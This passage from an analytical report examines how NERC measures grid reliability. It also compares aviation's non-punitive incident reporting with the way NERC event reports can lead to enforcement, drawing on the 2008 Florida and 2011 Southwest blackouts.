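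Qualitrol's *Reliable Is Not the Same as Resilient*, a commentary from a maker of monitoring equipment, reports that the increase was spread across much of the year. A single storm therefore could not have caused it. NERC pointed to the age of these plants and how owners now use them. Most large coal units are more than 40 years old, and their designers did not expect them to start and stop regularly, which wears out their parts. Owners also have less reason to pay for major repairs at a plant they expect to close soon.

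NERC tested this explanation with a survey. Montalbano quotes the results in *NERC 2026 State of Reliability Bears Warnings for Colorado*, along with a rise in the forced outage rate of coal plants from 11.2% to 14.1%. NERC asked owners about units whose outages had increased substantially and received 26 responses. Sixteen units had suffered damage that considerably prolonged their outages, eight had trouble getting parts or other supplies, and six had turbine blades that broke loose or vibrated. These figures add up to 30, so some units must have had more than one problem.

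NERC concluded that the answers "align with, but do not prove" the industry's account. That seems right, because the survey left out units whose outages had not increased and so could not show whether those units were younger or started and stopped less often. Outages for regulatory reasons had also grown more consistently since 2017 than outages from any other cause, though NERC found no link to a particular policy objective.

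Conventional plants performed better in the hardest winter week of 2025, which NERC attributed partly to owners' work to protect equipment from the cold. Batteries expanded about as fast as solar power and helped steady the grid's frequency. But data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW at once, by about 1,800 MW and 1,300 MW. The larger loss was in February, so it is presumably the one in Virginia that other accounts put at about 1,500 MW.

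NERC recommended more specific, measurable indicators of generator performance, which is sensible because the headline rate cannot distinguish frequent breakdowns from slow repairs. It also called for more trained maintenance workers, continued publication of incident analyses and lessons, and closer monitoring of batteries and of major events abroad. The advice on batteries followed a January 2025 fire that destroyed a 300 MW installation during routine testing, though NERC did not consider such failures a significant threat to the whole grid.

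### Steady scores and rare blackouts

NERC's chief executive, Robb, told Congress in written testimony in March 2026 that many operational measures showed strong trends but that close calls were common. Both can be true because the severity risk index barely reflects the risk of a rare catastrophe.

The blackout of August 2003 affected 50 million people, about an eighth of the nearly 400 million that NERC's system now serves. If an eighth of today's customers lost power for more than 200 minutes on average, lost load alone would add 75 points to that day's score, almost three times the highest daily total of 2020–2024 (26.09 points on 15 February 2021, during the Texas freeze). But if such a blackout comes once in 25 years, it adds an average of only three points a year. Doubling its probability would add three more, which is too little to detect in annual totals that varied by 65 points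 between 2020 and 2024 for other reasons.

The daily scores would give little warning either. FirstEnergy lost three 345-kilovolt lines before the 2003 collapse. With the capacities NERC assigns to lines of that voltage and the number of circuits in 2024, those three outages would add at most 0.2 points to a daily score that averages 1.35. The formula gives every line of the same voltage in an interconnection the same value, whether it is a spare or the last one supporting a city. The index does not measure where the lost lines are or whether operators know they have lost them, which is what made the 2003 outages dangerous.

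It also doesn't count serious threats that the grid withstood. The largest geomagnetic storm in more than two decades disturbed the grid from 10 to 12 May 2024. A storm in March 1989 had blacked out Quebec, but in 2024 operators had early warning and followed their procedures, and the grid stayed stable. None of the three days scored among the ten worst of the year. An analyst with only the scores could not tell that the grid had faced a serious threat.

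Another weakness is that NERC estimates lost load by counting customers, which can understate the loss when data centres disconnect. In July 2024, data centres drawing 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid at 60 points. If each point was one customer, the formula would give them about the same weight as 60 homes. It might not count them at all, because they disconnected themselves.

Operators can also keep the scores steady by working harder. Qualitrol argues that operators' growing reliance on cautious operation and special measures is itself a warning sign. The company sells equipment for detecting problems early, so it has an interest in this view, but the mechanism is plausible. If operators once had five ways to deal with the loss of a power plant and now have two, customers won't notice the difference until both fail.

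Precursors such as exceeded operating limits, wrong relay actions and emergency alerts give better evidence because they happen often enough to count, and a large blackout usually involves several such problems together. Their counts don't give the probability of a blackout, which depends on how failures combine, but a sustained rise in several of them would be a good reason to worry.

NERC's count of extreme days can miss a slow decline because its baseline moves. NERC calls a day extreme if its losses exceed the 95th percentile for the season over the previous four years, so about 18 days a year will qualify if nothing changes. In 2024 there were 19 extreme days for transmission, close to the expected number, and 26 for generation, five of them from one January storm. If performance gets slightly worse every year, the baseline gets worse too, and the number of extreme days may hardly rise.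 A fixed baseline from an earlier period would show the decline.

### More reports or more failures

A rise in the number of reported events has two possible explanations, because

reported events = actual events × share that companies report

Suppose a region has 10 large events and 80 small ones each year. Companies report all the large events, which are hard to hide, and half of the small ones, for a total of 50 reports. The next year NERC encourages more reporting, and companies report three-quarters of the small events. The total rises 40%, to 70, even though the grid performed the same as before.

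The size of the reported events can help show whether a rise in reports reflects better reporting or worse performance. Better reporting mostly adds small events, whereas worse performance should eventually add large ones too. Across North America, NERC counted one category 3 event without a weather-related cause in 2022, presumably the Odessa disturbance, and one in 2024. Counts of events this large are fairly complete but far too small to show a trend. NERC can also compare reports with its own measurements of the grid's frequency, which do not depend on companies' willingness to report.

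EOP-004-5 will soon take effect, and the number of reports on solar, wind and battery plants will probably jump when it does, even if the plants have improved. NERC could keep the series comparable by separately counting the losses that the old rules would have captured.

Changes to the databases have the same effect. NERC listed 5,915 conventional generating units for 2023 and 5,840 for 2024, but part of the drop came from a correction to how it counted combined-cycle units. It revised the severity risk index in 2019 to include transformers, lower-voltage lines and partial failures of power plants, so older published scores use a different formula from recent ones.

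### Whether NERC's own work made the difference

NERC's 2025 announcement *Grid Reliable and Resilient in 2024; However, Emerging Risks Create New Challenges* describes transmission as demonstrably more reliable, with shorter and less severe outages. The index is only weak evidence for this. Its transmission component was 8% lower in 2024 than in 2020, but it was lower still in 2022, and it does not measure how long a line stays out.

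In an infographic that accompanied the 2025 edition, NERC reported that the grid had recovered from Helene in half the average time for earlier Category 4 hurricanes. The comparison is based on few storms. Nearly 50,000 workers from at least 34 states helped to restore power after Helene and Milton, and utilities arrange such help among themselves. NERC publishes advice on strengthening lines against storms, but readers can't tell from this figure how much of the faster recovery was due to that advice and how much to the extra workers.

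The case is stronger for winter. About 8.2% of conventional generating capacity failed on 23 December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott. On the worst day of the January 2024 storms, 3.1% failed, and operators did not have to cut off any customers. NERC considers the recommendations that companies carried out after earlier storms effective, and judges the 2024 impact much smaller even allowing for the storms' size.

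Some improvement was likely even without NERC. Regulators write new rules after disasters, and whatever follows a disaster is usually milder. The Texas freeze and Elliott account for the four worst days of 2020–2024, so an ordinary cold spell would look like progress by comparison. Texas also imposed its own winter rules on power plants after 2021, and owners had lost enough money in the freeze to want better protection.

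In the 2025 figures, conventional plants did better in the hardest winter week but worse over the year as a whole. A general improvement in the fleet cannot explain that pattern. It is limited evidence that work on cold-weather protection succeeded while age and wear continued to reduce performance. The figures do not show who deserves the credit, since NERC's standards, state rules and the owners' own interest all encouraged that work.

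Compliance does not guarantee reliability either, because a plant can complete every step on a list and still freeze. In November 2026 NERC found that most generators had prepared for extreme cold but that serious risks remained (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*).

A proper test would compare plants that had completed the recommended work with plants that had not, at the same temperature. If the work helped, frozen pipes and instruments should have become rarer at the plants that completed it, while failures unrelated to cold, such as worn turbine blades, should show no such difference. GADS already records a cause for each outage, and NERC could match those records with weather data and each owner's progress. Outside researchers would need the same plant-level records to check the result, because the industry-wide figures in the *State of Reliability*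 are not detailed enough.

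## What non-punitive reporting means and whether it brings out more information

Plant-level records can show which relay had the wrong settings, but they rarely show why a technician loaded an old file or why nobody checked it. NERC has to learn that from the people involved, who may expect to be fired, or their company to be fined, if they answer frankly. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem since the 1960s. Some set up non-punitive schemes in which, within stated limits, a report does not expose the reporter to a penalty.

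### Protections that are easy to confuse

"Non-punitive" often appears next to words such as "voluntary" and "confidential", as though they all meant the same thing. They describe different properties, and a scheme can have one without the others:

| Property | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | No rule requires the report | The authority may still punish what the report reveals |
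| Confidential | The recipient knows who reported but keeps the name secret | A court or a disclosure law may force the name out |
| Anonymous | Nobody can identify the reporter, including the recipient | Nobody can ask the reporter a follow-up question |
| Inadmissible as evidence | Courts may not hear the report in certain kinds of case | Other evidence may prove the same facts |
| Immune from penalty | The authority will not impose certain penalties | The employer may discipline the reporter, and victims may sue |
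| Free of blame inside the firm | The employer will not discipline the reporter | The authority may still impose a penalty |

Denmark's aviation reporting scheme is both compulsory and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes a 2001 law that requires pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, protects them from penalties, and makes it an offence to reveal what they reported.

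Immunity from penalty can be narrow or broad. Under a narrow promise, an authority won't use the report as evidence but can still punish the same conduct if it learns about it from someone else. A broad promise protects everyone from punishment for an event once somebody has reported it. This gives people a stronger reason to report, but it lets a pilot, for example, escape punishment for something that hundreds of people saw.

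### Just culture and its line

In a just culture, people are not punished for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but they are held accountable for recklessness and deliberate violations. The technician who loaded an old relay file by mistake made an honest error. If he had known the file was out of date and loaded it anyway to finish early, he would have been reckless, because he would have been taking a known risk with other people's power supply.

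A common test for whether to blame someone is whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same thing. If every technician at the company skips the second check because managers never allow time for it, the technician is excused under this test and attention turns to the managers.

The legal line can be stricter. The main American aviation scheme waives penalties only for "inadvertent" violations, and Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's note, describes conduct that failed this test even though it wasn't deliberate. A federal appeals court explained the difference in 1982, in the case of a pilot who had landed an airliner at the wrong airport. Someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if he didn't want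 it to fall, because he chose to put it there.

People deciding whether to report have to guess which conduct will be punished. A company's promise of fair treatment offers little reassurance if a prosecutor may take a different view a year later.

### The aviation scheme

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United pilots reported the incident to their company's new internal reporting programme and United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

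The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces American aviation rules, started a national reporting programme in 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they did not trust the FAA. NASA, which studies human error in aviation but has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in April 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is still running and had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

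Anyone may report, including pilots, mechanics and cabin crew. Reports are confidential at first, and NASA's analysts can contact the reporter with questions. The analysts then make the report anonymous by removing every identifying detail and returning the slip with the reporter's name as a receipt, without keeping a copy.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current protections. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement, except for information about accidents and criminal offences. NASA passes reports of those on with the names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still put the violation on record. But it waives any fine or licence suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

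- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver covers the FAA's penalties but not an employer's discipline or a victim's lawsuit. Secrecy is the main protection against those, and the FAA says NASA has never breached it.

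### Accident reports in court

Congress gave a different kind of protection to the accident investigations of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the Board's report on an accident in a civil action for damages over that accident. Federal regulations apply this bar to the report that contains the Board's conclusions, including the probable cause, and define the investigators' factual report separately.

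The bar can extend to expert evidence that relies on the report. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a court struck out both the report and the parts of an expert's statement based on it. The bar lets the Board name a probable cause without deciding who pays damages. But it applies only to suits for damages, so it does not protect a pilot from losing a licence. A victim can also still prove the same facts with other evidence.

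### Peer review in nuclear power and transmission

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years to watch people work and interview them. The Institute gives the plant's managers a frank assessment and a grade, and keeps both from the public. The government's nuclear inspectors may read the assessment at the plant to check whether they have missed any serious problems.

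The Institute's reviews are confidential, but a poor grade can raise a company's insurance premium, and its chief executive has to face the heads of the other companies. This private pressure has limits. The Institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but change came only after the government regulator used its legal powers to order the plant to shut down in 1987, having learned that operators had slept on duty.

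Transmission companies built a similar body inside NERC, called the Transmission Owners and Operators Forum. It answered to NERC's board, and NERC's *Agenda* (2008) lists a revision of the Forum's charter for the board to approve in July 2008. The Forum had become independent by 2010 and is now called the North American Transmission Forum. T&D World's *Tackling Today's Reliability Challenges* describes its members as professionals dedicated to excellence in running the transmission system. Members visit one another's companies and confidentially share what they find.

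The Forum presents open and candid exchange among members as the key to better reliability. Such exchange is hard inside an organisation that can fine the members, which is probably a large part of why the Forum and NERC separated. The drawback, as with United's warning about the mountain, is that a company outside the Forum may never hear about a problem that its members have already solved.

### The argument for protection

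The case for non-punitive reporting has four premises:

1. The people involved in a failure know things about it that nobody else can easily find out.
2. Fear of punishment makes them keep some of this to themselves.
3. Protection from punishment makes them more candid.
4. The safety gained is worth more than the deterrence lost.

All four have to be true. If people would report anyway, for example, protection gives up deterrence for nothing.

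### What the people involved know

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) quotes a NASA official who said that 70% of the system's reports contained information about human error. Some people reported mistakes they had told nobody else about. Radar can show that an aircraft flew too low, but not that its pilot thought the controller had cleared the descent.

Langhorne Bond, the FAA's administrator in 1979, told Congress that his regional directors had learned nothing significant from NASA's reports. He also said that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. If he was right, the FAA could rely on witnesses and its own records.

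Bond's figure is a good reason not to rely only on the person who made the mistake. But a witness can rarely explain why someone else made a mistake, and others often need that explanation to avoid repeating it. Power grids have better recorders than aviation did in 1979, so NERC depends less on people to establish what happened, though it still needs them to explain how the wrong file got into the relay.

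### Fear and silence

According to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), many near collisions went unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared enforcement. The FAA gave no figures, but the statement is more credible because it describes a weakness in the agency's own system.

In 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 ahead, as Moxon reported in the trade press. Dutch authorities prosecuted three controllers over the incident in 2000. Flight International later reported that Dutch controllers were filing half as many incident reports as before, while a Eurocontrol official saw no similar fall across Europe. The comparison is rough, but it makes a cause specific to the Netherlands more likely, and the prosecution is the obvious one.

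In 1971 the British MP Norman Tebbit proposed a trial period in which pilots who reported near misses would not be disciplined. The minister turned it down, saying there was no evidence that the possibility of discipline deterred pilots from reporting (Hansard, 1971). Tebbit said that air traffic controllers had told him the opposite. The minister's argument was weak, because unreported near misses leave little evidence and the trial could have produced some.

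The best counter-example comes from the grid, where companies report their own violations to a body that can fine them. In the Energy Bar Association's *Discussion Regarding the NERC and Regional Entity Hearing and Appeal Processes* (2008), Robert Wargo, an enforcement manager at ReliabilityFirst, said that most known violations of NERC's standards came from companies' own reports. The standards already carried penalties at the time.

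Companies had reasons to report their own violations that a pilot may lack. An auditor might find the violation anyway, and regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a company took compliance seriously. Wargo's figure also covers only the violations that came to light, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden. Still, it suggests that evidence about pilots should not be applied directly to companies. A pilot fears losing a licence and can decide alone whether to report. In a company, a manager and a lawyer may have to approve an engineer's frank account before it reaches NERC.

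People fear disclosure as well as penalties. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007). There was no new penalty, but people had lost confidence that their reports would stay private, and a promise of immunity alone might not have reassured them.

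### Reports before and after the rules changed

Most of the evidence on candour comes from counting reports before and after a change in the rules:

| Change | What happened to reports |
|---|---|
| The FAA ended immunity for near midair collisions after 1971 | Fell so far that the FAA abandoned the scheme |
| NASA took over reports from the FAA in 1976 | Rose about tenfold |
| Denmark had to disclose reports in 1997 | Halved between 1996 and 1998 |
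| The Netherlands prosecuted three controllers in 2000 | Halved among Dutch controllers |
| Denmark guaranteed secrecy and immunity in 2001 | "Clear improvement" after two years |

The first two results come from Eisenbraun and the last from a paper at ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. Dekker and Laursen, who study safety in organisations, conclude that every system that moved to confidentiality saw a huge increase in people's willingness to report. It is reassuring that all these results agree, but none comes from a controlled experiment, and several rules often changed together. For example, Denmark's new law also made reporting compulsory, so some of the improvement may not be due to immunity.

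Most of the tenfold rise in reports in 1976 seems to have come from trust in the organisation receiving them, rather than from the waiver of discipline. The FAA had already offered to waive discipline in its own programme the year before, with little result. The main changes in 1976 were that reports went to NASA instead of the FAA, and that pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the scheme.

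The end of immunity after 1971 is better evidence that a formal promise matters. Eisenbraun writes that the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, but FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) shows it lasted from 1968 to the end of 1971. The FAA said it would keep encouraging reports and respond to them in a "positive rather than disciplinary" way. The number of reports collapsed anyway, so pilots evidently had little trust in an assurance that did not bind the FAA.

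Counts can also mislead when an agency fails to record all the reports it receives. After the government dismissed most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. Moore (1987) recounted in *Aviation Safety* that a consumer group obtained the raw reports and found that many had never reached the FAA's database. The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

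More reports do not necessarily mean more candour, either. NASA expected more than 100,000 reports in 2023, 52% more than in 2020, and took the rise as a sign of a healthy safety culture (AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*). But far fewer aircraft flew in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Reports to a charter-aviation scheme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gave both better safety and lower participation as possible reasons.

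Radar records could provide an independent check on pilots' reports, much as frequency measurements do for NERC. Researchers would also have to check the content of the extra reports, because a pilot who wants only the waiver can file a short, vague report.

### The price in lost deterrence

Protecting people from punishment when they report problems can make flying safer. On a dark night near Las Vegas, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. A single report might have looked like one pilot's confusion, but his was the second of its kind, so NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedures there.

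It is much harder to say how many accidents such warnings prevent. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, and accepts that nobody can know the number. The FAA found no statistical correlation between reported near collisions and actual ones, although collisions are so rare that a real connection could be hard to detect. FlightGlobal reported on an audit that found European air traffic management getting safer in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. A Eurocontrol official blamed the lack of progress in those two areas on weak legal protection. Safety can evidently improve without better reporting, at least when auditors measure it partly by compliance with safety requirements.

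Reports may also become less useful as they accumulate. According to an FAA notice, the Civil Aeronautics Board, an earlier regulator, gave up a voluntary near-miss programme because new statistics were repeating the old ones.

The loss of deterrence is a little easier to estimate. The original 1976 terms protected everyone involved in an incident as soon as any of them reported it. Bond told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and had to drop another 116 because of the immunity. On those figures, the immunity blocked about a quarter of the cases. He also said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

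John Burton, the congressman who led the inquiry, thought the FAA was exaggerating. About 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. He found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures in another 40%. Defenders of the scheme added that none of the abuses involved an accident, injury or death.

Suppose that protecting reporters from punishment brings in 10,000 more reports a year, which produce about 36 alerts, but that weaker deterrence also leads to 2,000 more violations. If one alert in 100 prevents an accident, the scheme prevents 0.36 accidents a year. If one violation in 10,000 causes an accident, the extra violations cause 0.2 a year and the scheme is worthwhile, but at one in 5,000 they cause 0.4 and it does more harm than good. No published study seems to have measured these rates well enough to settle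 this, so the claim that protection always does more good than harm rests on judgement.

The FAA and the aviation organisations reached a compromise in 1979. It ended the protection for everyone involved in an incident except the reporter, limited the waiver to people with no earlier violations and required reporters to prove that they had filed in time. Reports then grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, although critics had feared that people would stop reporting. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month.

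Part of that growth had causes other than candour. Air traffic increased, airlines began forwarding reports from their internal schemes, and each person in an incident now needed to file separately to qualify for the waiver. But the growth suggests that a scheme can survive without protecting repeat offenders or people who never reported. Penalties are most needed to deter those same people, so the compromise probably recovered much of the lost deterrence while losing only a modest amount of information.

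## How NERC event reports can lead to enforcement

NASA can promise pilots confidentiality because it has no power to punish them. Power companies have no such intermediary. They send disturbance reports to their Regional Entity, which can also open cases against them. Event analysis and compliance investigation are formally separate, but a company cares about who will read its report and what they may do with it.

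### Florida, 2008: one inquiry for two purposes

On 26 February 2008, an engineer working on faulty equipment at a substation near Miami switched off two levels of relay protection. A short circuit followed, and the relays that should have isolated it immediately were off. Millions of customers lost power, many of them for several hours. *NERC Case Notes*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the losses as 22 transmission lines, 4,300 MW of generation and 3,560 MW of load. Morgan Lewis (2009) gives the lost load as 3,650 MW, so one of the two firms probably swapped two digits.

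FERC's enforcement office and reliability engineers conducted a single non-public investigation with NERC and Florida's Regional Entity at the time. It covered both the causes of the blackout and whether anyone had violated a standard. On 8 October 2009, about 19 months after the blackout, FERC approved a settlement in which Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million penalty. According to the company's announcement, FPL (2009), shareholders would bear the cost, with $10 million going to the United States Treasury, $10 million to NERC and $5 million to grid improvements beyond those the company had already planned.

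This was the first settlement to come out of a reliability investigation led by FERC's enforcement staff, and one of the largest civil penalties FERC had approved. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009) refers to "possible violations". Because the company settled, nobody had to prove those violations at a hearing.

The public record also doesn't show how the investigators got their evidence. Because one inquiry served both to explain the blackout and to support enforcement, an outsider can't tell which facts the company's engineers volunteered and which the enforcement lawyers demanded. An engineer at another utility could reasonably conclude that there was no difference between the two.

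### What FERC decided in 2010

In July 2009, while the Florida investigation was still open, NERC sent FERC the first three-year assessment of its own performance. It included complaints from companies that event analyses took longer when a compliance investigation ran at the same time or followed soon after, and that the link between the two programmes made companies reluctant to provide information. NERC proposed to clarify the boundary between the two so that companies would keep exchanging information openly.

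FERC responded on 16 September 2010 in its order on the assessment. The commissioners supported a clearer boundary and gave NERC this guidance:

- A compliance investigation and an event analysis of the same disturbance should run at the same time, and both should start as soon as possible.
- The event analysis team should send everything it obtains to the compliance staff of NERC and the Regional Entity as it comes in, including the team's questions and the companies' answers.
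- Information should generally flow only in that direction. Compliance investigators may pass facts back only if the analysts need them for an important warning to the industry.
- Nobody may use the results of an event analysis in place of a compliance investigation, or to prejudge one.
- People from the industry may take part in event analyses but not in compliance investigations.

FERC staff could also ask for the material on American companies. A footnote extended the guidance to inquiries smaller than a full event analysis and said that information pointing to a possible violation should go to compliance staff "in all cases".

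FERC's order thus kept the analysts and their conclusions separate from enforcement, but let enforcement staff see the evidence the analysts collected. Companies had complained that what they told the analysts might reach enforcement staff, and under the order it routinely would.

### How good FERC's reasons were

One of FERC's reasons was that data may be lost unless someone secures it quickly. That is a good reason to make companies preserve their records and to start both inquiries early. But investigators could still ask for the preserved records later, so the risk of losing data does little to justify sending every answer to compliance staff.

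FERC also wanted to avoid duplicate requests. If investigators can read the analysts' file, the company's engineers don't have to produce the same diagrams and logs twice while still repairing the damage. Federal regulations let investigators demand those records anyway, so, for records, the order mainly affects how soon they see them.

The order treats records and explanations alike, but the efficiency argument is sound for records and weak for explanations. A relay's log exists whether or not anybody writes a report, but an account of why nobody checked the relay exists only once somebody gives it, and a company that fears enforcement would hold that account back.

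The commissioners' concern about bias was better founded. Industry volunteers may go easy on a company whose problems resemble their own, so FERC kept them out of compliance investigations. It also barred NERC and the Regional Entities from letting a company carry out the preliminary analysis used to decide whether to investigate it, and required their own staff to take an active part. This was a sensible precaution because companies write most event reports themselves.

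The one-way flow of information protects the investigation more than it protects the company. Compliance staff receive the file whether or not they have opened a case, so they don't have to reveal a case by requesting the file from the analysts, some of whom may work for other companies. But the engineer answering the analysts' questions can't tell whether there is a case either, so a careful lawyer would advise the engineer to assume there is one.

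This guidance dealt fairly well with the complaint about delay but did much less about reluctance, apart from the rule against prejudging a case. FERC had some reason to be sceptical, because NERC's summary of the complaint gave no figures and companies have an interest in weaker enforcement. FERC could have asked NERC for evidence, such as a comparison of how fully companies answered questions before and after they learned of an investigation. Instead, it told NERC to report within six months on how it had clarified the boundary. It also wanted NERC to explain a reorganisation that February, which had put event analysis and investigation in the same department.

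### What NERC's manuals tell companies

Three months before the order, two of NERC's technical committees had set up a working group to design a common process for event analysis. They asked the group for, among other things, a clearly defined way to separate compliance issues from event analysis. The group's manual, which NERC's board endorsed in February 2012, did little to separate the two. In it, NERC told companies to assess their own compliance with the standards after an event and to write a report on it, in proportion to the event's significance. NERC also suggested that they appoint someone to liaise between their event analysts and compliance staff.

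The manual has since gone through four revisions, in 2013, 2015, 2016 and 2019. These are the main differences between the first version and version 4.0:

| Subject | 2012 manual | Version 4.0 (from January 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The company assesses its own compliance and writes a report | No such instruction |
| Confidentiality | Protects material that the company, its Regional Entity or NERC believes to be critical infrastructure information or commercially sensitive | Protects whatever the company designates as confidential, as well as critical infrastructure information |
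| Access for governments | In cross-border events, each government sees only the data of companies in its own country | By taking part, an American company acknowledges that its reports may go to government authorities on request |
| Order to preserve data | For every event in category 3 or above | For those events if the Regional Entity or NERC considers it necessary |

The compliance self-assessment has disappeared, but the revision history doesn't show when or why. NERC may have decided that the instruction discouraged participation, or it may have moved the subject to its compliance documents, which the 2012 manual already referred readers to.

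In version 4.0 of the manual, NERC does not instruct anyone to send event material to compliance staff, nor does it promise to keep the material from them. A company that read only the manual would learn that the government can ask for its reports, but would not learn of FERC's 2010 guidance.

Both versions rely on Section 1500 of NERC's Rules of Procedure, which governs confidential information, including business secrets and details of critical infrastructure. These rules keep reports from the public, competitors and anyone planning an attack. The 2012 manual also required companies to share full reports with one another only through a secure website, whose users had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Before sending a lesson to NERC, the company and its Regional Entity had to remove anything that identified the company.

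NERC's process keeps event reports secret from outsiders, but not from the people who can impose a fine. By contrast, a pilot's report to NASA is, with a few exceptions, secret from the regulator too.

The 2012 manual includes a template data-preservation notice that a company lawyer would recognise as the kind of letter that comes before a lawsuit, though an engineer might see it as ordinary care with evidence. The company must keep operators' logs, recorded telephone calls, managers' emails, deleted files and internet histories for 120 days, and produce them on request. It must also confirm within 24 hours that it has received the notice.

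### The Southwest, 2011: a technical report and six settlements

On 8 September 2011 a technician at Arizona Public Service missed steps in a switching procedure, and a 500-kilovolt line tripped. Under the N-1 criterion the grid should have kept working after losing one line. Instead, equipment kept tripping over the next 11 minutes until San Diego lost power. According to FERC's *News Release* (2015), more than five million people in Southern California, Arizona and Baja California were without power for up to 12 hours.

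This time, FERC and NERC staff published a technical report. It came out in spring 2012, less than eight months after the blackout, with 27 findings and a recommendation for each. The technician's mistake had started the sequence, but the staff put most of the blame on poor planning and on control-room operators' inability to see what was happening in neighbouring systems.

Enforcement was slower and less visible. FERC's *Stipulation and Consent Agreement* with Arizona Public Service describes a non-public investigation by FERC's enforcement staff and NERC under FERC's investigation rules. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) adds that its reliability engineers were involved. Six settlements followed between July 2014 and May 2015. Energy Policy Update's *Feds settle on final 2011 Southwest blackout penalty* (2015), a blog post, lists them all:

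| Organisation | Role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service | Utility whose line tripped first | $3.25 million |
| Imperial Irrigation District | Utility in southern California | $12 million |
| Southern California Edison | Utility in southern California | $0.65 million |
| Western Area Power Administration | Federal agency that sells and transmits power | None |
| California ISO | Grid operator for most of California | $6 million |
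| WECC | Reliability coordinator for the region at the time | $16 million |

The penalties total $37.9 million. The federal agency paid nothing because an appeals court had ruled in August 2014 that FERC could not fine federal agencies under the reliability law.

WECC was in an awkward position because, as the Regional Entity for the West, it policed companies there while also running the centre that was supposed to watch over the whole western grid. It received the largest penalty of the six. By 2015 a separate organisation, Peak Reliability, had taken over as reliability coordinator.

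The technical report gave enforcement staff a public sequence of events and an account of where each organisation had fallen short, so they would have known where to look even if they used nothing else from the technical inquiry. This was true despite FERC's rule against prejudging violations, because a finding that a company failed to study the loss of a neighbour's line comes close to describing a violation even if it doesn't cite the standard. NERC also took part in both inquiries. The public documents don't show whether investigators used what employees had told the technical team or asked them the same questions again.

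This case is evidence against the companies' complaint about delay. The industry had the technical findings more than two years before the first settlement, so enforcement delayed the lessons only briefly, if at all. But most events get much less attention from senior officials than a blackout of this size, and delays may be more common for those events.

The case is more worrying for candour, because the organisational causes NERC most wants companies to describe can also bring them the largest penalties. The employer of the technician who made the first mistake accounted for less than a tenth of the penalties, and WECC for about 42%. That split is fair if the main failures were in planning and oversight.

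The utility got some credit for cooperating. Energy Policy Update's *Arizona utility fined $3.25 million over 2011 blackout* (2014) reports that FERC cited its cooperation and its voluntary efforts to fix the problems. The utility could spend $1.25 million of the penalty on improvements that went beyond what the standards required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC's $3,250,000 Enforcement Action Against the Arizona Public Service Company Provides Guidance* (2014), a law firm's note, adds that enforcement staff also reviewed the company's compliance programme when they assessed the penalty. The size of the settlement doesn't show how much credit the utility got for cooperating, and neither would a comparison with the other five entities, because their roles in the blackout were so different.

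### Lighter treatment of small violations

Few violations involve a blackout. By 2010 NERC was enforcing 95 standards against more than 1,800 registered entities, and many violations were failures to keep the right paperwork. NERC and the Regional Entities handled these much like dangerous violations, with a long record for each, and a backlog built up. At a NERC board meeting in November 2011, FERC commissioner John Norris called the backlog unsustainable and a distraction.

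NERC had already begun to sort violations by risk in September 2011. The more serious ones still led to notices of penalty, either in full or in a shorter spreadsheet form. Lesser problems that a company had already corrected went into a monthly "find, fix, track and report" spreadsheet, with no penalty. IRC (2011), a council of grid operators, supported the change and asked that the industry help prepare NERC's progress reports. FERC accepted the scheme in March 2012.

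The scheme still leaves a record. FERC's *Forty Sixth Determination Letter* (2022) states that, in one batch of these cases, the company has fixed the problem and certified the fix, and the Regional Entity may check later through an audit, a spot check or a request for information. A company that falsely certified a fix would therefore be taking a considerable risk over a minor violation.

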